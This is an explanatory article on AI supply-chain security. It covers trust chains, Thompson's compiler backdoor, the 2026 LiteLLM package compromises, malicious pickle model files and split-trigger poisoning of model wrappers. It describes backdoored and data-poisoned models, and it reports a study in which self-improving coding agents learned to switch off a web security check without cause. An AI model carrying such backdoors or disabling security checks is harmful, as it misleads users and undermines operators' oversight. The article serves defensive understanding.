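# Chain of trust in AI tools: how a compromised algorithm, dataset or training system affects the finished product

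## The parts an AI tool is built from, and how trust passes between them

An AI tool, such as a chatbot, a translation service or a program that sorts X-rays, is software that relies on a trained model for its main work. The company whose name is on the tool usually wrote only a small part of it. The rest includes packages written by volunteers, text that strangers put on the web, a model that another company trained, and rented machines. Together these parts form the tool's *AI stack*. An *artifact* is a stored product of one step that later steps use, such as a dataset, a package or a file of model weights. A *dependency* is a component that another component needs. A *transitive* dependency arrives through another dependency, without anyone having chosen it directly.

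A person who alters one of these parts can change the finished tool without direct access to it. Security specialists call this a supply chain attack. How far the attack gets depends on what each party checks before accepting a part from its supplier.

### From web crawl to answer

An online shop has a customer-service assistant on its website. A customer asks whether she can still return a pair of shoes after five weeks, and the assistant answers. The shop bought the assistant from a software vendor, which made it from a *base model*, a trained model from which others make new ones. The shop is invented, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) catalogues the steps and the software in the table, among others.

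| Step | Artifact | Who is responsible | Typical software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Raw web pages, with a record of when and where the crawler found them | A crawl operator, such as the non-profit Common Crawl | Apache Airflow, Apache Kafka |
| Cleaning | Filtered text without duplicates, plus a vocabulary file | The dataset's maker or the model developer | Apache Spark, Hugging Face Tokenizers |
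| Training | The base model's weights | The model developer, often on a cloud company's machines | PyTorch, NVIDIA's CUDA and NCCL |
| Fine-tuning | A small add-on to the weights (an adapter) | The vendor, with a labelling firm for the example dialogues | Label Studio, PEFT |
| Packaging | A compressed model file | The vendor, and the model hub that stores the file | AWQ, ONNX, Hugging Face Hub |
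| Serving | The running assistant and its answers | The vendor and its cloud provider; the shop supplies the policy documents | vLLM, FAISS, Guardrails AI, Kubernetes |

The first artifact, text collected from websites, is unstable because website owners can change their pages at any time, and no version number records the change. Cleaning software then removes duplicates and junk and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Someone also decides how much of the data comes from each type of source. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) gives the example of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. These proportions are stored in a configuration file, and anyone who can edit it can bias the model.

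Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model, over millions of small steps. Few organisations can pay for this, so the vendor downloads a base model and fine-tunes it on example conversations between customers and shop staff. A common method leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a separate set of weights, called an adapter. The adapter works properly only with the exact version of the base model it was trained on, and no package manager enforces that match. Packaging then reduces the weights' numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run. The compressed copy usually keeps the original's name, though it can give slightly different answers.

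When the question about the shoes arrives, the serving software searches an index of the shop's documents for the return policy, gives the model the passage and the question, and passes the model's output through a filter. A fault in these steps can be hard to notice. If the vendor replaces the model that turns documents into searchable vectors but forgets to rebuild the index, the assistant will answer from less relevant passages without raising an error.

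The Coalition for Secure AI notes that different teams typically handle the main stages and that the model sits in separate storage between them. At every handover, then, a team receives a file that another team made and a third party stored. For this reason, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026), which divides the same process into eight stages, treats the stages as security boundaries. For packaging alone, the survey lists tampered weights, malicious adapters, a manipulated vocabulary file and unsafe loading code.

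### Four layers and 392 million lines of code

Cesarano and Monperrus, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology, sort the software behind an AI product into four layers. Data acquisition collects and prepares the data. Model training turns data into weights. Integration and inference connects the model to prompts, documents, tools and filters, and runs it for users. The fourth layer, the cross-cutting substrate, supports the other three. It consists of containers (sealed bundles of a program and everything it needs), *build pipelines* (which automatically test, assemble and publish software or models), monitoring, the operating system and the drivers for the graphics chips.

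To find out how large all this is, they built a reference stack. They first listed the roles it had to fill, such as a training orchestrator or a model registry, and used a large language model to help find candidate open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. Then they checked that every role had at least one project and fixed each project at a released version.

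The resulting stack has 48 projects, which declare 4,664 direct dependencies and pull in 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages another 309 million, about 392 million in all, so each line an operator chose brings in nearly four more. The substrate, the layer that has least to do with AI, holds 51 million of the 82.6 million chosen lines, and a compromise there reaches every layer above it.

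The count leaves a good deal out. For components in C and C++, the researchers recorded only direct dependencies. The count also omits what a program picks up while it runs, such as the graphics driver or the Linux kernel underneath a container, because package managers cannot resolve these links. Comments, blank lines and generated or copied-in files do not count as code. Datasets and weights have no lines of code, so the count leaves out the two artifacts that most affect what the assistant says.

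The 392 million figure is best read as the size of one plausible stack. A vendor need not run all 48 projects, and one that rents a closed model over the internet installs far less, though the rest still exists on the provider's machines, where the vendor can't inspect it. The number of packages probably matters more than the number of lines. Suppose each of the 11,508 packages had a one in ten thousand chance of carrying malicious code, independently of the others. The chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9999^11,508, or about 68%. The rate is made up and real packages are not independent, but the calculation shows how a stack can be likely to contain malicious code even when each package is almost certainly safe.

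### What the vendor can check

When the vendor downloads the base model from a *model hub*, a public site for sharing models and datasets, four mechanisms help it decide whether to accept the file.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters whether the file holds one sentence or a whole model, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. The developer publishes the hash, the vendor computes it again on the downloaded copy, and a mismatch means the two files differ. But an intruder who can replace the file on the hub may also be able to replace the hash shown beside it.

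A *signature* lets users detect when a file has been swapped. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly these bytes. An intruder without the secret key can swap the file but cannot produce a valid signature for the new one.

Neither device shows how the weights were produced. For that, the vendor needs *provenance*, a record of where an artifact came from and how its maker produced it, including the dataset, the version of the training script, the cluster and the date. Anyone can write such a record, so the training system signs it together with the hash of the weights. A signed statement about an artifact, or about the process that produced it, is called an *attestation*. It lets the vendor check who made the claim and which file it concerns, but not whether the claim is true.

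The vendor also has to get the developer's public key from somewhere. Say it came with a download program, whose signature the operating system checked during installation, using keys that came with the computer. The vendor then accepts the model because it trusts the download program, the program because it trusts the operating system, and the operating system because it trusts the machine. This is a *chain of trust*, a sequence in which trust in each component rests on trust in the one before it. The *chain of trust* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the strict form from which the idea spread. When a computer starts, each piece of software must measure the next before passing control to it.

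Few links in an AI stack are that strict. Vendors often choose a base model because its developer has a good reputation. In guidance issued with agencies of seven other countries and updated in March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends using reputable sources. It calls this a simple and effective step that does not remove all risk, which seems fair.

### The first link

No earlier component checks the first one in a chain of trust. NIST's *roots of trust* entry describes these first components as "inherently trusted" and concludes that they must be secure by design. The chain itself cannot confirm that they are secure. If the first component is bad, it can approve a bad second component, and every later check will pass.

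Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, built a working example and described it in his Turing Award lecture. He gave the lecture in October 1983 and published it the next year as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). His subject was the compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into the binary file that a machine runs. Compilers are often written in the language they compile, so an older version compiles each new one.

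Thompson's argument has three steps. First, a program can print an exact copy of its own text, including any extra code its author adds. Second, a compiler can retain information that has been removed from its source. Thompson wrote into the C compiler's source that the vertical tab is character number 11, compiled it, and could then delete the number from the source because the binary already contained it. Third, he combined these ideas by making two changes to the compiler. One inserted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen signal, into the Unix login program whenever the compiler compiled it. The signal was a password known to him. The other reinserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled its own source. After one compilation he could restore the clean source. Anyone who read it would find nothing wrong, but every compiler built from it would still contain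 both changes.

Ken Thompson concluded in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Reading source code does not help if the tool that processes it is compromised. Thompson used a compiler for his attack, but he added that an assembler, a loader or the chip's microcode would have worked as well.

The trick takes little effort. Russ Cox, who led work on the Go programming language, asked Thompson for the original program. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (Cox, 2023) shows that it consists of 99 lines of code and a 20-line script, which Cox ran successfully on a simulated Unix system. Lecture notes from NYU describe a 2009 worm, Win32.Induc.A, that used the same method in the wild against the Delphi compiler. Programs other than compilers can also carry the attack. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux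 Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) altered a small utility that trims finished programs and never reads source code. They placed it among the roughly twenty ready-made programs from which the Linux distribution NixOS builds itself. The utility passed the alteration on to each later copy of itself and to almost every program in a complete graphical installer, although all the source code was clean.

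Thompson's moral may be too strong, since nobody writes a whole stack alone. David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, thinks complaints about trusting others are a waste of time, and says that people in 1984 lacked a way to verify software independently. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes one. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the source again, and compares the output with the suspect binary. If the two match bit for bit, the binary corresponds to its source, and an attacker would have had to corrupt both compilers to fake the match. Cox adds that nobody needs Thompson's backdoor when there are far easier ways to attack a supply chain.

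Wheeler's answer depends on getting identical output from identical input. Software can usually do this with some care, but two runs of the same model training procedure give different weights, so the vendor cannot use this comparison to test the base model. Thompson's question also applies directly to AI coding agents that write improved versions of themselves after scoring themselves on practice tasks. Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested such agents in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*. After poisoned practice tasks about fetching web addresses, one agent developed instructions for itself that often led it to switch off a standard web security check in later fetching tasks where nothing called for doing so. Such contamination often survived further rounds on clean tasks. The attack is less dependable than Thompson's. On another agent, it succeeded only after the researchers changed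 one of the agent's internal prompts, which a real attacker could not do. Still, in such a system each version approves the next, and no human has to be involved at the start.

### Damage to machines and damage to behaviour

An attacker who gets into the assistant's stack can cause a *code compromise* or a *behaviour compromise*. In a code compromise, the attacker's program runs on somebody's machine, where it might copy passwords or open a way in for later. In 2026, a tampered release of LiteLLM, a package for calling AI models, copied cloud credentials. In a behaviour compromise, the attacker changes what the model says or does. For example, someone might slip doctored conversations into the fine-tuning data so that the assistant sends customers who mention a certain product to a fraudulent refund page. A virus scanner would find nothing, because every program on the vendor's server is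 the one the vendor installed. Reinstalling the software removes a code compromise but not a behaviour compromise, because the fault is in the model's weights and is copied with them.

A compromise in an AI tool's code can change how its model behaves. The Coalition for Secure AI points out, for example, that a compromised Python package could silently alter training data. A bad model also does more harm the more access the vendor gives it. An assistant that only writes text can mislead a customer, but if it also has write access to the order database, the same fault could lead it to change orders.

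Changes to ordinary program code are also easier to inspect than changes to a model's weights. Suppose the shop's return rule were written in code that accepts a return if at most 30 days have passed. If someone changes 30 to 300, comparing the old and new files shows one altered line, and a reader can understand what it does. The assistant learned the rule from examples, and its file of weights contains no line about returns and no 30. The file holds a very long list of decimal numbers that the model multiplies and adds to produce each word, and what the model learned is spread across them. Comparing the versions before and after full retraining gives another very long list of small differences, and nobody can tell by reading it which ones affect shoe returns.

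Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour is written as explicit logic, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour one cannot infer from inspection alone. Compiled programs blur this distinction somewhat. They are also hard to read, which is why Thompson's trick worked, but they have a source that people can read and, with Wheeler's method, match to the binary. The closest equivalent for a model's weights is the data and the training script, and running those again gives different weights. Techniques exist for explaining what happens inside a model, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes the field as still evolving, so for now the vendor mostly has to test the model by using it. A backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears, so it will pass tests that don't contain the trigger.

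### An intact file can still be a bad one

Hashes and signatures establish only an artifact's *integrity*, meaning that it is exactly what its maker released. They don't establish its *trustworthiness*, meaning that it deserves to be relied on. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that for datasets, such checks verify the data against the source but do not cover changes made before publication. If the developer trained the base model on poisoned web pages without noticing, it will sign the poisoned weights in good faith, and the vendor's checks will all succeed. They will also succeed if an attacker inside the training cluster tampers with the model before the developer signs it.

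Honest makers also release things their users would not want. Wheeler recalls that in 2016 people discovered that an update of Microsoft's Visual Studio had been inserting telemetry calls, which report on a program's use, into the programs it compiled. It did this by default and with little documentation. Checking that a copy was authentic would not have revealed the calls, because every copy was what Microsoft had shipped. Wheeler's own method would not typically have caught them either, because it shows only that a binary matches its source, and someone must still read the source to find unwanted code.

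A compressed copy of the base model fails a hash check against the original because its bytes differ, but it may still be sound. To judge whether it is, the vendor has to check where the training data came from, who made the copy and how, and how the model performs on test questions. The test questions are also an artifact that someone could tamper with, which would make the test results worthless.

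## The LiteLLM compromises of March and October 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source program that passes an application's requests to AI models. Twice in 2026, attackers put a malicious version of it on PyPI, the Python Package Index, where Python programmers get most of their packages. In March they stole a publishing token, a secret that works like a password, and uploaded the files themselves. In October they took control of the project's own build pipeline, which produced a version that stole passwords but had a valid signature, because the file had not been altered after it was signed.

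### Why LiteLLM holds so many keys

Every AI provider has its own interface, so an application written for one provider's models needs changes before it can use another's. LiteLLM offers a single interface and translates each request into the provider's format. The vendor of the shop assistant could use it to send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or to change providers without rewriting the assistant. LiteLLM can run inside one application or as a gateway, a shared server that all of a company's applications use to reach their models.

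For each provider, LiteLLM needs an API key, a secret string the provider uses to identify and bill the customer. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, the gateway stores the keys for every provider a company uses, controls which employees may use which model, and tracks costs. ITPro reports 97 million downloads a month. The number of users must be far lower, because build pipelines often download the same package on every run.

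LiteLLM also tends to run where other secrets are stored. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) cites a warning from the security firm Socket that these can include cloud logins and database connection details. An attacker with the vendor's cloud login might even reach its fine-tuning data and weights, but researchers describe theft in both LiteLLM attacks.

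### March: from a security scanner to PyPI

The March attack began with Trivy, an Aqua Security program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their build pipelines. In early March a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy's extension for the code editor VS Code and obtained credentials with write access. According to Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026), Aqua discovered the break-in but didn't replace all of its secrets, and the group kept its access.

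On 19 March TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a poisoned release of Trivy. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) adds that the group took over 75 of the 76 tags of Trivy's GitHub action, a ready-made step for adding the scanner to a project's pipeline. A tag is a label, usually a version number, that points to one state of the code, and whoever controls the repository can point it to another. A project that used one of these tags to request an old version of the action would therefore have received the malicious code.

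LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three mistakes that together let the attackers in. The pipeline did not specify a version of Trivy, so it installed the poisoned one. All its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could access information intended for other steps. That environment also held the credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container image registries, stored as fixed values that stayed valid until someone changed them. The poisoned scanner read these credentials and sent them to the attackers.

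On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, TeamPCP used the PyPI token to bypass LiteLLM's pipeline and upload version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when an application loaded one of LiteLLM's files. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* explains that version 1.82.8 also installed a startup file, which Python runs every time it starts, even if the application never uses LiteLLM. The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys programmers use to log in to other machines. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also tried to spread to neighbouring machines and left behind a program that fetched more software from the attackers.

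A programming mistake by the attackers led to the malware's discovery. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor when his computer ran out of memory and stopped responding. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that the malware was starting new processes in an endless loop. McMahon traced the problem to a LiteLLM package that, according to *Anatomy of a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), he had never installed himself. The installer had fetched it because the plugin depended on it. He decoded the hidden part of the package and published a warning. PyPI blocked both versions about 40 minutes after the first upload.

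Trend Micro thinks that if the attackers had written better code, nobody would have noticed and they would still be copying secrets. That may be an overstatement, because the two versions had no counterpart on GitHub and someone might eventually have spotted this, though nobody had by the time McMahon's computer froze.

LiteLLM was compromised late in a longer campaign. Kiran Raj of the security firm Endor Labs told ITPro that in a month the group had reached five software ecosystems, including GitHub's automation service, the container registry Docker Hub and the JavaScript package registry npm. Its targets included a second security tool, Checkmarx's KICS. Raj thinks the group chose security tools deliberately, because they run where valuable credentials are. Scanners need broad access to do their job, and the attackers got into LiteLLM through the one that checked its pipeline for weaknesses.

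### Why pinned versions were safe

Like McMahon, other people could receive the malicious version without asking for LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that frameworks for building AI agents, among other tools, could install it as a transitive dependency. By default, Python's installer takes the newest suitable version of a package, and for part of that day the newest LiteLLM was malicious. PyTorch's users had a related problem in December 2022, when someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI and the installer for PyTorch's nightly test versions downloaded it instead of the genuine dependency of the same name.

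The usual defence is *version pinning*, in which the programmer specifies the exact version of each dependency and the installer fetches it even when a newer one exists. LiteLLM says that its official Docker image, a ready-to-run container for the gateway, was unaffected in March because its build pins its dependencies and does not rely on the compromised PyPI packages. To protect someone in McMahon's position, the pins must also cover transitive dependencies. Programmers do this with a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package in the installation.

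How much a pin protects depends on what it refers to. PyPI does not let anyone reuse a filename, so a pin to LiteLLM 1.82.6 kept referring to the same harmless file. A pin to a Trivy tag gave no such protection, because TeamPCP could move the tags. Pinning by hash avoids this problem because altered code has a different hash. Dholakia and Jaff announced that LiteLLM would pin the packages and actions in its pipeline by hash.

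Pinning keeps out repairs as well as attacks. A company that stayed on 1.82.6 out of caution would have kept a flaw, since repaired, that let a user with read-only access take over the gateway. Dholakia and Jaff therefore also planned a waiting period before LiteLLM adopts a new version of any package. A one-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions from March and the one from October, which was on PyPI for less than two hours. Waiting only works if somebody else examines the new version in the meantime, as McMahon did by accident in March.

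### How many organisations the March release exposed

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes, but it asks everyone who installed the package without pinning a version between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their machines. It probably chose the longer window because PyPI first blocked the files and only later, by 16:00, deleted them, and because the company preferred to warn too many people rather than too few.

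The damage is harder to measure than the time. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports figures that two security firms, Hudson Rock and CloudSEK, published in August based on stolen data.

| Estimate | Who made it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 online services, 10,000 pipeline workflows and 500,000 machines | Researchers within days of the attack, according to Xakep | Affected systems, possibly those of the whole TeamPCP campaign |
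| 433,909 files and 2,488 company domains | Hudson Rock, according to Help Net Security | Files in a stolen archive, and the domains to which the firm could assign 118,829 records from pipeline machines |
| About 434,000 files and close to 2,500 organisations | CloudSEK, according to Help Net Security | Stolen files, and organisations with secrets in them |
| 434,000 pipelines | Xakep | Apparently the same files, described as pipelines |

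The last row looks like a misunderstanding. Hudson Rock assigned 118,829 records to 2,488 domains, about 48 each, so one company can account for dozens of files. The number of downloads also suggests that the files greatly outnumber the victims. ITPro put LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month at the time, which comes to about 88,000 in an average 40 minutes. That would make roughly five files per download, which is possible because the startup file in 1.82.8 ran every time Python started, but the archive might also contain material from TeamPCP's other attacks.

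The two firms agree closely on the number of organisations. Help Net Security describes CloudSEK's dataset as separate from Hudson Rock's, but the two have almost exactly the same number of files, so the firms may have worked from copies of the same collection. If so, their agreement is only weak evidence that the number of organisations is correct.

CloudSEK also stresses that it counted organisations whose secrets appear in the data, not confirmed break-ins. Many files contain passwords and keys but no company name, email address or server name, so some organisations are probably missing from the count. Other files can point to the wrong company. One contained the email address of a programmer at the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the pipeline belonged to a subsidiary, AdsWizz, which could be identified only from the address of an internal server. About 2,500 seems a reasonable figure for the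 number of organisations with exposed secrets.

Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, confirmed with several victims that the data is genuine. Xakep reports that one of them, a very large American technology company, told him in August that it had replaced all its secrets long ago. He checked and found that nearly all of them still worked.

Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data written by hired experts, confirmed at the end of March that it had suffered a security incident tied to the LiteLLM compromise, TechCrunch reported. The attack thus spread through a software package to a supplier of training data. The amount of data stolen remains unconfirmed. A post on the website techfordev puts it at 4 terabytes, but the post is a weak source because it dates the start of the LiteLLM attack to mid-March, before the malicious versions existed.

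### October: a key left valid since May

On 27 May 2026 someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, which the company uses to manage AI agents. Staff noticed the mistake quickly, overwrote the file's entry in the repository and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But in its root-cause analysis of 23 October, the company admitted that "key revocation did not occur for the master key" (quoted in The Hacker News, *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens*, 2026). Anyone who had copied the key before staff overwrote the entry could still use it to open the platform more than four months later.

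An unknown attacker used it on 10 October. The platform's agents needed an access token to propose code changes on GitHub. The token that the attacker found there belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no limits on its rights, so it gave the attacker full control of every repository. A cautious design would have given the agents their own account with few rights. The same evening, the attacker used this control to run jobs in LiteLLM's pipeline that sent out the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, and deleted the job records minutes later.

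The attacker then waited eleven days. On the morning of 21 October, they overrode the rules that protect the release code from unauthorised changes and altered the release pipeline to fetch its source from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen.

Normally, an authorised engineer at LiteLLM starts a release, and a special account tied to one device in the company's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. It is unclear whether the attacker knew about the change or was lucky.

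The pipeline published version 1.107.0 on PyPI at 11:39 UTC and the matching container images seven minutes later. LiteLLM (2026) wrote that its own release pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The attacker then also deleted the records of the release.

The malicious code again ran whenever Python started, even if someone started it to check whether the machine was infected. The attacker had added three files to the package and left LiteLLM's own program unchanged, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). Besides the usual cloud and developer credentials, the malware searched for the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex, Claude and Cursor, and tried to read the provider keys in the gateway's database. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security firm Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads.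 Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense.

This time the official Docker images were malicious too, including the one tagged "latest", which many people install without naming a version. Users who stayed on an earlier version and customers of the private enterprise edition were safe.

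Some early coverage, including Help Net Security's report and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, gives a different cause. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM believed that the attacker had taken the tokens from the logs of an exposed internal server. It had noticed that the coding tool Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in text that LiteLLM recorded. The company has since said that some of its early assumptions were inaccurate or incomplete, and it treats the analysis of 23 October as the authoritative account.

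### Which of the March repairs helped

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt much of its release process. It replaced its keys and hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate. It separated tests, security scans and publishing so that a compromised scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials. It stopped storing a PyPI token in the pipeline and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publisher scheme, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named pipeline that proves its identity with a short-lived credential. It also began signing its container images and introduced the approval account tied to the office device.

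The separation and the pinned scanner closed the route that TeamPCP had used, but the October attacker used a different one, so the attack did not test them. Trusted Publisher probably did make the attack harder. With no long-lived token to steal, the attacker could not upload a file from outside and had to go through the pipeline, which took more steps and more stolen accounts. Once inside, though, the attacker got more than TeamPCP had, because the pipeline delivered the PyPI package and the container images together, with LiteLLM's signature.

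The signature gave no protection in October because the malicious release came from LiteLLM's own pipeline and was correctly signed. Dholakia and Jaff had introduced signing so that users could tell a real LiteLLM release from a fake one published with stolen credentials. That was a sound defense against attacks like the one in March, when the files came from outside. In October, a customer who verified the signature before installing would have had more confidence in a malicious program.

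The approval rule might have stopped the attack, or at least slowed it, if it had still been in force. It is hard to be sure, because the attacker had the organisation owner's rights and had already used them to override other protections. The two-person rule that replaced it was weaker than it sounds, since such a rule protects against one stolen account only if the thief cannot use that account to get the second. LiteLLM wrote on 21 October that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls", but these were not very independent, because the master key led to the owner's token, and that token led to both of the others.

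A different check, tracing each package back to published source code, could have exposed both attacks. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reported that the compromised March versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, had no matching release in the official GitHub repository. Anyone who required a package to have a published source, or a build record that led back to one, would have rejected them. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code each should have been built from.

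In October, the official source for 1.107.0 was on GitHub, and IT-Administrator reports that it did not contain the malware. Comparing the release with that source would probably have revealed the three added files. The container image's build record named its source as Berri-AI/litellm, with a hyphen that is not in the real repository's name. A person could easily miss the hyphen, but a program that accepted only the exact name would have refused the image. Users could have found this evidence by checking where the release came from as well as who had signed it.

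The October attack was detected faster than the March one, but the package took longer to remove. TecnoAndroid reports that several security firms noticed the attack within six minutes of publication, and a researcher at Upwind reported it 27 minutes after publication. PyPI blocked the package 77 minutes after the report, so the malicious version was available for 104 minutes, more than twice as long as in March.

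Both attacks exploited exposed keys that had not been revoked. Aqua replaced only some of its secrets in early March, and TeamPCP used what was left. LiteLLM replaced its own keys after that attack, then missed one in May. Revocation is hard because a company has to know every place where a key is in use, and cancelling a key too early can stop its own systems. That may be why people put it off, and why Beaumont could still find working secrets in August.

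After the October attack, LiteLLM said it was revoking every token for all its internal systems and suppliers' platforms. It also replaced its image-signing key, and in November it moved to keyless signing, which leaves no permanent key in the pipeline for an intruder to steal. Keyless signing alone would not have stopped the October release, because the hijacked pipeline could have obtained a valid signature through the normal process.

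## Malicious model files on public model hubs

The LiteLLM attackers hid their program in a software package. A file of model weights should hold only numbers, but some formats can also carry a program that runs when someone opens the file. The vendor of the shop assistant would probably get its base model from Hugging Face, the dominant model hub, which hosts more than two million models. Anyone can open an account there and upload a model.

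### Why opening a model file can run a program

During training, a model's weights are Python objects in the computer's memory, mostly large tables of numbers with names and shapes. To save them, a program converts these objects into a sequence of bytes, which another program later converts back into objects.

Pickle, a module that comes with Python, does this by storing instructions. A pickle file is a list of small commands, such as "take this number", "find the function with this name" and "call it with these values", which Python follows in order to build a copy of the original object. This makes pickle very flexible, but it also lets whoever writes the file choose which functions Python calls. An attacker can name a function that starts another program, and Python will call it before the user has asked the model a question. The rest of the file may contain a working model, so the user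 has no reason to suspect anything. PyTorch, the training software in the vendor's stack, relies on pickle for its traditional model files.

A safetensors file contains only data, with no commands. It begins with a list of each table's name, shape and position, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. The blog Hive Security recommends safetensors as the safest choice because it cannot execute code by design, and suggests extra scrutiny for models that don't offer it. The loading program could still have a bug, but that is a much smaller risk than using a format that calls functions in normal use. Safetensors does not protect against a backdoor in the numbers themselves.

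Malicious pickle files have been a known problem since at least February 2024, when the security firm JFrog disclosed about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face. The hub now displays scan results from JFrog and another firm, Protect AI. These scanners read the commands in a pickle file without running them and look for calls to functions that an attacker might use. They can miss an attack because Python and its libraries contain a huge number of functions, and a harmless-looking one may be able to start a program indirectly.

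*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites research by Liu and others, who built pickle files that evaded current detection tools such as PickleScan. It also cites PickleBall, a framework by Kellas and others that analyses the loading process and restricts what a file can call. Restricting calls should work better against new attacks than a list of known dangers, though it may also block a harmless model that does something unusual. Another study cited in the paper found that unsafe formats remain common on Hugging Face, even though users have had a safe one for years.

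### What safetensors leaves exposed

A model's page on the hub contains the weights and other files that determine how a program loads the model and processes its input and output. Some developers also distribute a wrapper, the program that connects the model to its users.

| File | What it is for | What an attacker could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Loading script | Builds the model's structure in Python before the weights go in | Run a program on the user's machine |
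| Configuration file | Holds settings, such as the number of layers or the script to use | Make the loader run different code, or change how the model generates text |
| Chat template | Arranges the conversation into the text that the model processes | Add hidden instructions to every conversation |
| Wrapper | Prepares the prompt, calls the model and formats the answer | Change the answer after the model has produced it |

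Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, has an option called `trust_remote_code` that lets the library run code from the model's folder. Switching it on may be the only way to load a model with an unusual structure, but it brings back the danger that safetensors removed. Nguyen and colleagues found programmers who had switched the option on in the same line of code that named a model with a known security problem.

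Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the July 2026 intrusion into the company's own systems began with a malicious dataset. The dataset used a loading script and a configuration file, rather than model weights, to run code on one of the company's processing servers.

An attacker can also alter an AI tool's answers by changing the files around the model, without running any obviously harmful program. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed only a model's wrapper and configuration file, not its weights. They hid a marker in the wrapper and stored hashes of the marker and the wrapper's text in the configuration file. When the assistant runs, the wrapper recomputes both hashes. If both match, it changes the model's answer, for example by adding text at the beginning. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged.

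The attack is called conjunctive because both conditions must hold. Splitting the trigger makes it harder to find. When the researchers put the whole trigger in one of the two files, the attack still worked but was easy to detect. With the split trigger, someone who inspects only the configuration file finds two meaningless strings, and someone who inspects only the wrapper finds a check with no clear purpose. The hash of the wrapper also protects the attacker's work, because editing the code switches off the hidden behaviour.

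Arif and colleagues tried this on fifteen open and closed models that handle text or images. One of the hashes depends on a secret key that the attacker never publishes, so someone has to supply the key on the machine where the assistant runs. The method therefore suits a dishonest contractor who helps install the assistant better than a stranger who uploads a model. A stranger could use one of the simpler versions, but someone who read the wrapper could discover the attack.

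In either case, the vendor could find that the hash of the weights matches the developer's and still have an assistant that gives altered answers. The hash has to cover every file that affects the answers, including the wrapper and the templates.

### How far flagged models spread

Scanning helps only if people act on the results. To find out whether they do, Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026. Some contained code that could run while the model was loading or in use, and others had hidden structural changes that could alter their answers. The researchers searched public GitHub code for the models' exact names. They also looked for software packages from the same projects, models that others had derived from the flagged ones, and Hugging Face Spaces, which are web applications that visitors can use directly.

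| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models they found there | How far these had spread |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 projects |
| Packages from GitHub projects | 68 | 185 packages |
| Derived models | 136 | 419 models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

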